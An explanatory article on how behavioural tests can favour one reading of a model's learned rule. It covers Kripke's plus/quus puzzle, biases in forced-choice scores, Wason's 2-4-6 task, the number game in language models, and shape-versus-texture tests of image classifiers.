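# Do behavioural tests of a model's learned rule or concept systematically favour one interpretation?

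## Why the same behaviour can fit several learned rules

A machine-learning model's learned rule is the regularity in its input that it uses to answer. An image classifier may use outlines or surface patterns, and a language model may use the meaning of a question or its wording. A learned concept is a rule for what falls under that concept. Training does not produce a written statement of the rule, so researchers commonly infer it from behaviour. They give the model test items and ask which rule would have produced its answers. Often more than one rule would have, and the design of the test can then favour one of them.

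Suppose a learner has seen only green diamonds, which its teacher calls "dax", and purple circles, which its teacher calls "fep". It must then name a green circle. It will answer "dax" if it goes by colour and "fep" if it goes by shape, and the training examples support both answers equally well. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) used this case in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* to introduce their experiments on how learners generalise. They expected people to answer "fep", because people tend to extend a new name to objects of the same shape.

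A reading is a candidate description of the learned rule, such as "it goes by colour". Another green diamond would be a shared item, because both readings predict "dax" and the answer cannot separate them. The green circle is a diagnostic item, because the two readings predict different answers. The question is a forced choice, because the learner has to pick "dax" or "fep" and cannot reply "neither" or "a bit of both".

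If only these two colours and two shapes existed, there would be four objects and sixteen ways to assign the two labels to them. The training examples leave four of the sixteen. The model's answer on the green circle leaves two, and its answer on the purple diamond leaves one, so a finite record can fix the label of every object. Tests of real models never cover every possible input. Even a black-and-white picture of ten by ten pixels has 2^100 versions. If a record misses just one of them, reversing a fitting rule's answer on that picture gives another rule that fits just as well. Dasgupta and colleagues write that extrapolation is "always underdetermined by data".

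The rules that still fit after an extra training example need not be contrived. Suppose the teacher adds a purple diamond and calls it "fep". Diamonds now carry both labels, so shape alone no longer explains the training examples, and a learner that looks for a single deciding feature should call the green circle "dax". Another learner may compare each new object with all the examples it remembers, on every feature at once. The green circle was already a tie for that learner, because its colour matches the daxes and its shape matches the feps. The purple diamond doesn't break the tie, because it shares neither colour nor shape with the green circle. The extra example therefore rules out the shape interpretation but leaves at least two others.

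### Plus and quus

The best-known version of the argument comes from philosophy. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagined someone who has never added numbers of 57 or more and who now has to work out 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus":

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

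Every sum she has ever done is a shared item for plus and quus, so her history gives the sceptic nothing to explain away. If she wants to go on as before, he insists, she should say 5. Kripke granted that the suggestion is "absolutely wild". It is not logically impossible, however, so some fact ought to refute it, and he went looking for one. Among the candidates that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) lists are the simplicity of the addition hypothesis, a machine that embodies addition, and the speaker's disposition to give sums. The last one fails in an instructive way. Nobody has a disposition to add numbers too large to take in, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it departs from addition only there. (Kripke endorsed neither this argument nor the solution he sketched; he presented it as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke",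 a phrase that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* quote.)

Kripke's sceptic asks a more fundamental question than anyone who tests a model. He allows complete knowledge of the speaker's mind and behaviour, and still asks what makes it true that she meant plus. A tester can enter 68 + 57 and read the output, but faces the more ordinary problem that some sums will always remain untested.

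In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's argument to the evaluation of language models. A model's training data correspond to the speaker's past sums. A benchmark adds more cases, sometimes deliberately unfamiliar ones, but the record stays finite and a quus-like rule can still fit it. On Kripke's account, speakers manage despite the same limitation because a community keeps correcting them, whereas a model under test is judged against what Barman and colleagues call a "frozen record" of judgments about fixed cases.

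Some of Barman and colleagues' models come close to behaving like a quus machine. They trained SmolLM-135M, a small language model, on sums of numbers with up to six digits. It got about 95% of such sums right, 16% when the numbers had one or two more digits, and none when they had three or four more. This drop alone does not show that the model had learned a rule other than addition. A person who loses track halfway through a forty-digit sum is still adding, despite the mistakes, and Barman and colleagues concede that longer numbers test both the ability to represent the numerals and the ability to apply the procedure.

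In a second experiment, Barman and colleagues spelled out a digit-by-digit addition procedure in the prompt and asked models to write down every intermediate state. On 100 five-digit problems, the larger model, Qwen3-32B, got 90 sums right but wrote a correct sequence of states for only 24 of them. The other 66 correct answers are not evidence that the model followed the procedure. It is unclear how the model reached them, because the states it wrote down are also output and may not accurately reflect its computation.

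*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, says more generally that two models with identical input–output behaviour may run very different computations, one built on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts. This matters because the match extends only to the inputs that someone has tried. If the models behaved identically on every possible input, the brittleness would never show.

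So no finite test proves that a model has learned a particular rule, but tests can rule out alternatives. An answer of 125 to 68 + 57 rules out quus with a threshold of 57. Quus with a threshold of 1,000 still fits that answer, but one more sum, with numbers above 1,000, can rule it out too. Real models make slips, so a careful tester will want several diagnostic items before rejecting a rule. Even then, the tester cannot eliminate a rival rule that nobody has thought of.

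*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives a mathematical account of how far observations can narrow the possible interpretations of one class of systems. These are agents that correctly predict the effects of their decisions in their training environment and pick whatever they expect to work best. The paper's example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, where blood pressure also affects the outcome. Two internal models of the world fit every observation of this system but imply different choices for patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds fixed. On a scale from −1 to 1, the observations confine the advantage that the system expects from one treatment over the other to between −0.4 and 0.8, which is too wide a range to exclude either choice. In other cases the limits are tight enough for an observer to prove that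 the agent will not take a certain decision, and this tends to happen when the new condition was already common in training. The proof assumes a competent, optimising agent, and many trained models fit that description only roughly.

### Two things called bias

When the data fit several rules, a learner's tendency to settle on one of them (or some mixture) rather than another is its inductive bias. Dasgupta and colleagues showed this with three simple learners trained on the same points in a plane, where one coordinate decided the label and the other was irrelevant. They then added examples with a new value of the irrelevant coordinate. A linear logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, did not change its answers on the combination they had held back. A Gaussian process, which classifies by similarity to the training points, changed its answers a lot. A small neural network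 fell in between.

Language models have inductive biases too. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on strings such as "aabb" and "aaabbb". These strings all follow two rules: they have equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a comes after a b. A prompt like "abaa" breaks the second rule, so the training data don't determine how to continue it. The model still completed such prompts with equal numbers of a's and b's 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs with different random seeds. The researchers also trained two more models with an additional signal, helpful in one case and misleading in the other. All three models reached the same minimal error on ordinary test strings but differed widely on the rule-breaking prompts. The researchers therefore attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias.

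Researchers can also build in such a bias. Barman and colleagues gave another small model, Qwen3-0.6B, a way of marking digit positions that lines up the columns of a sum, but no instructions for carrying. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, its accuracy on numbers three or four digits longer rose from zero to 34%.

A test asymmetry, by contrast, is a feature of the test that credits one reading more often than the model's use of it warrants. Suppose the tester prints the green circle in a saturated green with a faint, ragged outline. A learner that gives colour and shape equal weight will mostly answer "dax", because the colour is easier to make out than the shape. The tester records that the learner goes by colour, although the printing caused the result. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise a similar objection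 to a well-known test of image classifiers, in which the texture cue covers the background as well as the object.

A bias in the learner and a bias in the test produce the same lopsided score, so a single score cannot distinguish them. The tester can separate them by varying one thing at a time. If the score shifts when the tester redraws the outline and leaves the learner unchanged, at least part of the original result came from the test.

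Testing on more items of the same kind will not correct a bias in the test. Suppose a model follows colour on exactly half of diagnostic items when both cues are equally visible, but faint outlines in the test set raise that share to 60%. With 100 items, the 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so a typical result will be roughly compatible with the true 50%. With 10,000 items, the margin shrinks to about one point, and a typical interval of 59% to 61% excludes the true value. Adding items reduces the random error from item selection, but it does not remove the bias, which affects every item. Chance differences between training runs are another source of random error, and reducing it requires training with more seeds.

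### Preference, sensitivity and reliance

Even a perfectly balanced test may measure something other than what the researcher intended, because "the model uses colour" can mean at least three things.

A driver at a traffic light can use two cues, the colour of the lit lamp and its position, with red at the top. Preference is which cue the driver follows when the two conflict. If a technician installs the lamps upside down, so that green shines from the top, going would show a preference for colour and stopping a preference for position. Sensitivity is how well the driver can use a cue that appears alone, such as colour on a single-lamp signal or position in a black-and-white film. Reliance is how much the driver's performance falls when someone removes a cue from an otherwise normal light.

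Suppose the driver follows colour at 95 of 100 upside-down lights, which is a strong preference. She also reads 99% of single-lamp signals correctly, so her sensitivity to colour is nearly perfect. But her reliance on colour is only one percentage point, because she reads 99% of ordinary lights correctly and still reads 98% correctly in the black-and-white film, where she uses the order of the lamps. A researcher who saw only the upside-down lights might wrongly predict that she would be lost without colour.

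Preference can also be high when sensitivity is low. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, give the example of an image classifier that identifies the shape in 8% of pictures whose shape and texture conflict, and the texture in 2%. Another identifies them in 80% and 20%. The ratio is four to one in both cases, so a score based only on the ratio is the same for both models, although the first can barely use either cue. A model's preference for shape can also rise over time only because it has got worse at identifying texture.

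Burgert and colleagues describe a mismatch between the cue a model prefers and the cue it relies on. A cue-conflict test forces a choice between two cues that point to different answers, and it measures only preference. A cue may win because it is more salient in the test picture, even though the model depends on another cue in natural pictures. The driver could show the same mismatch. If a faulty signal has a very bright green lamp at the top, she may well go by colour at night. On her usual commute, when a low sun washes out the lamps, she goes mostly by position and would make many mistakes without it.

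## How a forced-choice score can credit the wrong reading

A preference score usually comes from two counts. Suppose a model that names fruit sees a banana shape coloured orange and has to pick one of ten fruit names. "Banana" counts for shape, which will be reading A, and "orange" counts for colour, reading B. If the model gives n_A shape answers and n_B colour answers over the whole test, its score for shape is

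n_A / (n_A + n_B)

The tester discards "plum" and any other answer that falls in neither count. The two counts depend on several things besides how often the model goes by shape, so a score of 38% doesn't necessarily mean that it goes by shape 38% of the time.

Say that the model goes by A on a share a of the items and by B on a share b. The two shares may add up to less than 1, because on some items the model may use neither cue. Going by a cue does not guarantee that cue's answer, since the drawing may be too crude to recognise. Let r_A be the chance that the model recognises cue A when it goes by it, and r_B the same for B. The model then gives A's answer because of cue A on a·r_A of the items, and B's answer because of cue B on b·r_B. The share left over is

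g = 1 − a·r_A − b·r_B

The model has to answer those items too. Let q_A be the chance that a leftover answer happens to be A's, and q_B the chance that it happens to be B's. Over many items the score approaches

(a·r_A + g·q_A) / (a·r_A + b·r_B + g·(q_A + q_B))

A model that uses both cues equally ought to score 50%. Suppose it goes by shape on half the items and by colour on the other half, but recognises 50% of the shapes (r_A) and 80% of the colours (r_B). Out of 100 items, it gives 25 shape answers and 40 colour answers. If none of the other 35 answers matches either cue by luck, the tester discards them all and computes 25/65, or 38%. In these terms, Burgert and colleagues' complaint about texture that covers the whole picture is that r_B is larger than r_A.

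The gap widens if the model falls back on the second cue whenever the first one fails. Of the 25 items where it can't recognise the shape, it recognises the colour on 20. Of the 10 where it can't recognise the colour, it recognises the shape on 5. This brings the totals to 30 answers by shape and 60 by colour, so the score drops to 33%, even though the model still tries shape first as often as colour.

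A tester who knew both recognition rates could correct the distortion in the simpler case by dividing by them, since 25/0.5 and 40/0.8 both equal 50. But measuring those rates requires testing each cue alone, and the model may find a shape harder to recognise under a misleading colour than in a plain outline.

Answers based on neither shape nor colour can bias the score even when the model recognises every cue. Suppose a model answers by shape on 40 items, by colour on 40, and picks the first name listed on the remaining 20. If the tester always lists the shape answer first, shape scores 60%. Listing the colour answer first on half of the items would split the 20 evenly and bring the score back to 50%. An even split can still distort the score if the model uses one cue more than the other. If the model answered by shape on 60 items and by colour on 20, shape would account for 75% of those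 80 answers, but ten extra answers on each side would lower its score to 70%.

Two distortions can also cancel out. In the first example, if 15 of the 35 leftover answers match the shape by luck, shape and colour get 40 answers each. The score is then exactly 50%, even though the test presents colour more clearly than shape.

Readers can't detect any of this from the score alone. The test yields three totals (A answers, B answers and the rest), but only two can vary freely because all three add up to the number of items. Two totals aren't enough to determine the formula's six unknowns. The number of discarded answers is still worth reporting. In the first example, 35 discarded answers out of 100 would at least warn readers that something had gone wrong, but the test with the fixed list order discards none, so this total would give no warning.

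### When one reading contains the other

An item can match on shape but not colour, or the reverse. When one reading is nested inside another, the two can disagree only about items that fit the broader reading but not the narrower one. For example, every multiple of 4 is even, so "multiples of 4" and "even numbers" disagree only about even numbers that aren't multiples of 4, such as 6 and 10.

Suppose a model has to say whether each of 100 numbers belongs to a category. The test contains 60 multiples of 4, 20 other even numbers and 20 odd numbers. A model that uses the narrow rule, "multiple of 4", says yes to the 60 and no to everything else. If the answer key is "even number", the model scores 80%, because it gets the multiples of 4 and the odd numbers right. It gets all 20 of the other even numbers wrong, and these are the only diagnostic items, since the two rules give the same answer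 on the rest. A tester might conclude from the 80% that the model has a good but imperfect grasp of evenness, although it never used that rule.

The 80% score depends on the mix of items. On a test with 80 multiples of 4, 5 other even numbers and 15 odd numbers, the same model would score 95% against the same key. Likewise, a model that uses the broad rule scores 80% on the original test if the tester marks it against the narrow rule.

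Besides crediting a model with a rule it doesn't use, as in the number test, a single answer key can deny credit for a rule that fits everything the model saw. *GEAR* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that turns 1, 10 and 100 each into 1. The rule might reverse the digits, divide the number by itself, or return 1 whatever the input. On the input 12, digit reversal gives 21 and the other two rules give 1. He and colleagues had nine language models propose rules for 1,500 puzzles and found that the usual keys would mark about 80% of equally plausible proposals as wrong.

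Nested readings are especially vulnerable to response bias because the broad reading predicts "yes" and the narrow reading predicts "no" on every diagnostic item. The tester of the fruit model could swap the order of the names, but every multiple of 4 is even, so no item can reverse these predictions. Any "yes" to 6 or 10 therefore counts as evidence for "even numbers", whatever caused it.

Suppose that on the 20 diagnostic items the model uses each rule 8 times and answers from habit 4 times. If its habit is to say yes, 12 of the 20 answers (60%) fit the broad reading. If its habit is to say no, only 8 (40%) do, and the narrow reading scores higher. The model used the two rules equally in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from its habit.

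The shared items can't separate the readings, but errors on them can reveal the habit, because a yes to an odd number or a no to a multiple of 4 fits neither rule. Some equations use such errors to separate a habit from a rule. They need some assumption about how the habit carries over from one kind of item to another, because a model that confidently answers no to 7 may still tend to answer yes when it is uncertain about 10.

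### Questions that cannot expose a wrong guess

The choice of items can hide a wrong reading even if the model makes no slips and has no habits. Psychologists know this problem from *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960). Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it. The students wrote down their own triples, with a reason for each, and he told them whether each triple fitted the rule. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

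Wason's rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six students announced it on their first attempt, 22 first announced a wrong rule, and one never announced anything. The most common wrong rule was "increasing in intervals of two". A student with that rule in mind might try 8, 10, 12 and be told that it fits. Any other triple that increases by twos would also fit, because its numbers are in increasing order. Students who first announced a wrong rule had tried fewer than four triples on average before doing so, compared with eight for those who got it right.

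Hearing "no" may not help either. The triple 6, 4, 2 breaks both the real rule and the student's guess, "increasing in intervals of two", so the student still can't tell which is correct. The student can refute the guess only by hearing "yes" to a triple that breaks it, such as 2, 4, 7.

A tester who questions a model is in the students' position, except that the model gives the answers instead of the experimenter. If the tester suspects that the rule is "multiples of 4" and asks only about 8, 20 and 36, a model that uses "even numbers" will say yes every time.

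It would be wrong to conclude that a tester should always look outside the guess. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call an item a positive test if the guess predicts a yes, and a negative test if it predicts a no. Which kind can refute the guess depends on how it relates to the true rule, and they distinguish five possibilities. With number rules, they look like this:

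| Tester's guess | Model's rule | Positive tests that refute the guess | Negative tests that refute the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 4 | Even numbers | None | 2, 6, 10 … |
| Even numbers | Multiples of 4 | 2, 6, 10 … | None |
| Multiples of 4 | Multiples of 6 | 4, 8, 16 … | 6, 18, 30 … |
| Even numbers | Odd numbers | Every even number | Every odd number |
| Even numbers | Even numbers | None | None |

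As the first two rows show, a tester who uses only positive tests will never discover that a guess is too narrow, and one who uses only negative tests will never discover that it is too broad. Since the tester doesn't know which error the guess makes, a test of nested readings needs both kinds of item.

Klayman and Ha also show why positive tests are often a sensible choice. Suppose a classifier answers "dog" to 100 pictures out of 1,000, and the tester's guess about its rule also picks out 100 pictures, 60 of them correctly. Of the 100 pictures the guess picks out, 40 would refute it, compared with 40 of the other 900, or about 4%. A positive test, which uses a picture the guess picks out, is therefore nine times as likely to show that the guess is wrong. The argument applies only when the rule covers a minority of cases and the guess covers about as many cases as the rule, but Wason chose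 his example so that the obvious guesses would cover far too few.

Language models also favour positive tests when they have to find a hidden rule. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced the numbers with categories. A model might see a bat, a seabird and a tarsier and have up to 20 turns to work out that the rule is "animal". Twelve models played 100 games each, with success rates from 12% to 75%. Models whose tests were more often positive tended to do worse, with a rank correlation of −0.78.

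The design of the games helps to explain that result. The examples always came from a narrower category than the hidden one, so the models' guesses tended to start too narrow, and positive tests are useless for such guesses. Bertolazzi and colleagues had a language model label how each guess related to the hidden category, and almost all the players guessed too narrowly on more than half of their turns. Games that led the players to guess too broadly would have favoured positive tests, and the paper accepts that neither strategy is best everywhere. The correlation is therefore good evidence about this kind of game but weak evidence about how well the models test hypotheses in general.

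The names of the answers also affect performance. Klayman and Ha describe a version of the 2-4-6 task in which the experimenter answered "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or no. People made even fewer negative tests than usual but solved the task more often, because they treated DAX and MED as two rules and looked for examples of each. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this with language models. Among the six models that write out their reasoning before answering, the average success rate rose from 42% to 57%. Of the five that answer directly, three did worse. The new prompt also told the models to state a rule for each label, so the change of names may not account for the whole effect.

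### The number game

Narrow readings can also be favoured for a reason unrelated to the test. In Joshua Tenenbaum's 1999 number game, people see a few whole numbers produced by a computer program and judge whether the program would also produce some other number between 1 and 100. Several rules always fit the examples, and many of them are nested.

Tenenbaum's account of how people choose between candidate rules relies on the size principle. If the program draws its numbers at random from the h numbers that obey its rule, the chance of any particular one is 1/h, and the chance of a particular series of n numbers is 1/hⁿ. There are 25 multiples of 4 up to 100 and 50 even numbers, so 12 is twice as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one, and each further multiple of 4 doubles the odds. After 12, 40, 64 and 88, the odds are 16 to 1 in favour of "multiples of 4", provided the learner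 found the two rules equally plausible at the start. Four multiples of 4 in a row would be a suspicious coincidence if the rule were "even numbers".

The learner judges a new number by adding up the probabilities of all the rules that include it. If these two rules were the only candidates, 20 would be certain to belong and 10 would have a chance of 1 in 17, or about 6%. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) found support for the principle across a varied collection of datasets.

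So a learner that says no to 10 may have drawn a sound conclusion from the examples. Its answer would then reflect an inductive bias, not a test asymmetry. Whether the conclusion is sound depends on how the examples arose. If someone else had picked the four numbers without regard to the rule, and the program had only confirmed that each one fits, both rules would explain the confirmations equally well and the odds would stay even.

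This kind of caution is hard to distinguish from a habit of saying no, and language models differ widely in how often they say yes. Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, gave five models the number game and compared their answers with people's. For 24% of the questions, a majority of people said yes. With a plain prompt, Llama-3-8B said yes to 85% and GPT-3.5 to 4%. When the prompt first listed properties of the numbers, such as "even" or "divisible by 4", Llama-3-8B dropped to 23%.

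Padmanabhan and colleagues compared each model's answers with every rule that fitted the examples, rather than counting answers for A and B. They used F1, which combines the proportion of the model's yeses that fit the rule with the proportion of the rule's numbers that get a yes. F1 has advantages when a rule covers few numbers, but it doesn't remove the effect of response bias. A model that says yes to all 100 numbers gets an F1 of 0.67 for "even numbers" and 0.40 for "multiples of 4". A model that says yes only to the four numbers it has just seen, 12, 40, 64 and 88, gets 0.15 for "even numbers" and 0.28 for "multiples of 4", so the narrow reading scores higher even though the model has not generalised at all.

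It therefore helps that Padmanabhan and colleagues included an always-yes baseline and reported how closely the model's answers matched the winning rule. With the list of properties in the prompt, GPT-3.5 strongly favoured the smallest rule that fitted, but its answers matched that rule only a little better than without the list. It said yes 7% of the time. A reluctance to say yes would produce that pattern, but so might using the smallest rule and often failing to apply it. GPT-4o is a more convincing case, because with the same kind of prompt its answers closely resembled people's and it said yes about as often as they did.

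In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) studied the game in more detail with o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They used 255 sets of one to four examples, asked about every number from 1 to 100, and repeated the procedure ten times. They then fitted a version of Tenenbaum's model to the answers. Its candidates included rules such as "even numbers" and ranges such as 20 to 30. The share of initial probability given to rules was called the rule bias. The best-fitting rule bias was 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini, which would mean that o1-mini gave ranges no weight.

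The larger difference appeared when the players saw only one example. After a single number such as 15, people extended the concept to nearby numbers and to multiples of 5. In most such cases, o1-mini said yes only to the example itself. With four examples, the Bayesian model described o1-mini's answers about as well as it described people's.

Bazigaran and Sohn explain this by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the candidate that makes the examples most probable, however implausible it was at the start. Their candidate ranges include some that contain a single number. When the only example is 15, the range containing only 15 would have produced it with certainty, so this strategy chooses that range. A model built on this strategy fitted o1-mini better than the full Bayesian model did, and the improvement was largest for sets with one example. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to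 1 (the worst), the average mismatch fell from 0.49 to 0.42, so much of o1-mini's behaviour remained unexplained.

Reluctance to say yes could also produce the failure to generalise from one example, though this is an inference that Bazigaran and Sohn do not test. *A Bird's-Eye View of Naming Game Dynamics* (2020) describes a version of Tenenbaum's framework in which a learner extends a concept to a new item only if the probability that it belongs exceeds a threshold. Two learners with the same beliefs but different thresholds would then give different answers.

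Of the 33 rules that Padmanabhan and colleagues used, four fit the example 15: odd numbers, multiples of 3, multiples of 5, and numbers that end in 5. If all four are equally plausible at first, the size principle gives 25 a probability of 85%, because three of the four rules include it. A learner with a threshold of 50% accepts every number that ends in 5. A learner with a threshold of 90% accepts only 15, 45 and 75, and would probably reject the last two if ranges were also among the candidates. A second example, 35, rules out multiples of 3. The three remaining rules all include every number that ends in 5, so even the learner with the 90% threshold now accepts all of those numbers. That learner hardly generalises from one example but does so readily from two, much like o1-mini.

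A habit of saying no regardless of the evidence is a less likely explanation than a high threshold for saying yes. The habit would have kept reducing o1-mini's yes answers when it saw four examples, but the fit was good there, which is consistent with a high threshold.

The fitted model would not have detected a high threshold for saying yes. It allows for a stray yes to a number outside a rule, but not for a stray no to a number inside it. If o1-mini had a high threshold, that would therefore have distorted other estimates, possibly including the rule bias. Numbers close to an example tend to have middling probabilities, so a learner with a high threshold would reject many of them and appear to ignore ranges. The human figures are also averages over at least nine people, so a gradual decline around an example may partly reflect different people stopping at different points, and ten runs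 of one model need not show the same spread.

Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers could separate the two explanations. After seeing 15, a cautious learner should rate 25 well above 22, since several plausible rules include 25 and none of the four includes 22. A learner that has settled on "only 15" should rate both equally low.

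## Unequal cues: shape against texture in image classifiers

In the fruit example, the model's shape score was too low because the pictures made colours easier to recognise than shapes. Critics make a similar complaint about the best-known cue-conflict test, which uses images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. Its results persuaded many researchers that a common kind of image classifier identifies objects by texture.

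These classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which pass small filters across a picture and combine the results over many layers. Developers often train them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) compared the view that such networks assemble edges into parts and parts into whole shapes with the view that they mostly recognise surface patterns such as fur. Each view had some support. Visualisations of a network's later layers often highlight object parts, but a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels still included the right category in its top five predictions for 70% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 93% for ResNet-50, a standard network without that restriction.

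The simplest experiment removes one cue. When Geirhos and colleagues replaced photographs with black silhouettes or edge drawings, the networks did much worse than people. But the networks had trained on photographs, so they may have failed because such images were unfamiliar. The researchers therefore wanted more natural-looking pictures in which shape and texture indicated different objects.

The test images were made by style transfer, which uses a trained network to compare pictures. The technique starts with two pictures, such as a photograph of a cat and a close-up of elephant skin. It keeps the network's record of which features appear where in the photograph, but for the close-up it keeps only statistics about which features tend to occur together, regardless of location. It then adjusts the pixels of a new picture until its features match both the record and the statistics, producing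 a cat with elephant skin.

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 textures, spread evenly over 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck. The four networks in the main comparison had classified all of these images correctly. The researchers then made five pictures for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in total. They excluded from scoring the 80 pictures whose shape and texture came from the same category.

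Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. They were asked which object they saw, with no mention of shape or texture. Of the answers that matched either cue, the share that matched shape was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the training data were responsible, since local patterns are enough to classify many ImageNet images. They applied the style of a randomly chosen painting to every training photograph, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the restyled photographs gave the answer that matched the shape 81% of the time.

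### Where the test favours one cue

Style transfer applies the texture to the whole picture, including the background. In the image of a cat with elephant skin, the texture therefore covers a larger area than the cat does. Burgert and colleagues argue that this favours the texture answer, because a convolutional network pools evidence from every part of the image.

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, tested the effect of the background directly by laying white over it in six steps, from fully transparent to fully opaque. Their procedure came from experiments with children. Each network processed an "anchor" picture, a second picture with the same shape and a third with the same texture. Whichever of the last two pictures produced internal activations closer to the anchor's counted as the network's choice.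 ResNet-50 chose shape only 2% of the time with the original background, but slightly more often than texture on plain white. Every network tested chose shape more often as the background faded, and several chose it 70% to 80% of the time on plain white.

The new procedure does not explain the shift, because Tartaglini and colleagues found a very similar pattern when they used the original scoring method on the networks trained on labelled images. But painting the background white gives the cat a crisp outline as well as removing texture. The experiment shows that the score depends heavily on the background, but not which background would be neutral.

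Tartaglini and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 with random weights, which showed a fairly strong preference for shape despite having learned nothing. The likely reason is that the anchor and its shape match had the same outline in the same place, so many of their pixels coincided. When the team moved the objects to random positions, the trained networks still chose shape more often than texture, so overlapping pixels cannot fully explain their preference. In a last experiment, with unfamiliar shapes and textures at random positions, the untrained ResNet-50's rate of choosing shape fell to about 50%. The trained ResNet-50 had a higher rate overall, although some networks preferred texture when the objects were large.

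The texture images also keep their colours, and some keep pieces of contour, especially images of manufactured objects, which seldom have a distinctive surface. For "bottle", Geirhos and colleagues used pictures of many bottles side by side, reasoning that a group of identical objects looks like a pattern. A network might answer "bottle" because it recognises the neck of a bottle in the resulting image, which is a small piece of shape, but the test would count this as a texture answer.

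Kim and colleagues tested for such leakage by checking whether networks recognised stylised textures well in the same categories where they recognised silhouettes or edge drawings well. Pure textures should show no such link, but these did. The shape cue was also impure, because success with it tracked success with edge drawings but not with silhouettes. It therefore represented an object's lines better than its overall form.

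The answer options may have pushed people the other way. Each icon showed an object with a recognisable outline. Someone who noticed both the cat and the elephant skin but didn't know which to report might have picked the icon that looked most like something in the image. Burgert et al. and Tartaglini et al. both raise this possibility.

Geirhos and colleagues had told another ten people to ignore the shapes and click on the texture. These participants still showed a substantial preference for shape, which the researchers took as a sign that people find it hard to avoid using shape. However, the icons were the same, and many of the textures may have been unrecognisable. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both cues in the original pictures, the participants correctly named 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures.

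To estimate how far this difference could distort the human score, suppose a person with those recognition rates went by shape on half the pictures and by texture on the other half. The scoring formula would give them a shape score of 0.78 / (0.78 + 0.42), or 65%. If they fell back on the other cue whenever the first one failed, the score would be about 71%. The estimate is rough, because Kim and colleagues ran an online survey and the original participants were in a laboratory. Still, both figures are well below the human score of 95.9%. People probably do prefer shape in these pictures, but the unequal cues exaggerate how much. The effect of the icons remains unknown.

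The networks, by contrast, give a probability to each of 1,000 ImageNet categories, and the test keeps only the categories that fall under one of its own 16. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, the test records "cat", because rabbit is not among the 16. When Kim and colleagues restored the full list, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks named the shape in an average of 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%, compared with 20% and 30% on the restricted list. Geirhos and colleagues had noted that many of the pictures seemed hard for both people and networks.

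The restriction does not always change the ratio much. ResNet-50's shape score is just under 20% with the full list and 22% with the short one. The short list does hide how seldom the network recognised either cue. The ratio also hides this, as with the classifier that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures.

Kim and colleagues' comparison of training methods includes a case similar to that example. Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand tiny image changes designed to mislead it. One version of ResNet-50 given heavy adversarial training scored 74% for shape on the original test, against 22% for the ordinary version. But on cleaner pictures with only one cue in each, it was worse than the ordinary version at recognising both shapes and textures. Similarly, when they stored networks' numbers with less and less precision, the networks became less accurate but scored higher for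 shape on the original test.

### Taking one cue away

Burgert and colleagues used ordinary photographs rather than images with conflicting cues. They weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. This method, called cue suppression, measures how much a model relies on each cue.

The experiment used 800 photographs from 16 everyday categories. Cutting each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupted the object's global shape. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. A filter that smooths fine detail but spares strong edges weakened the texture, and conversion to greyscale removed the colour. Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph. They chose from an alphabetical list of category names, rather than icons that could influence their answers, or clicked "not clear".

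The table shows what share of its original accuracy each classifier kept. CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with captions, and ConvNeXtV2 is a more recent convolutional design.

| Classifier | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
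| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

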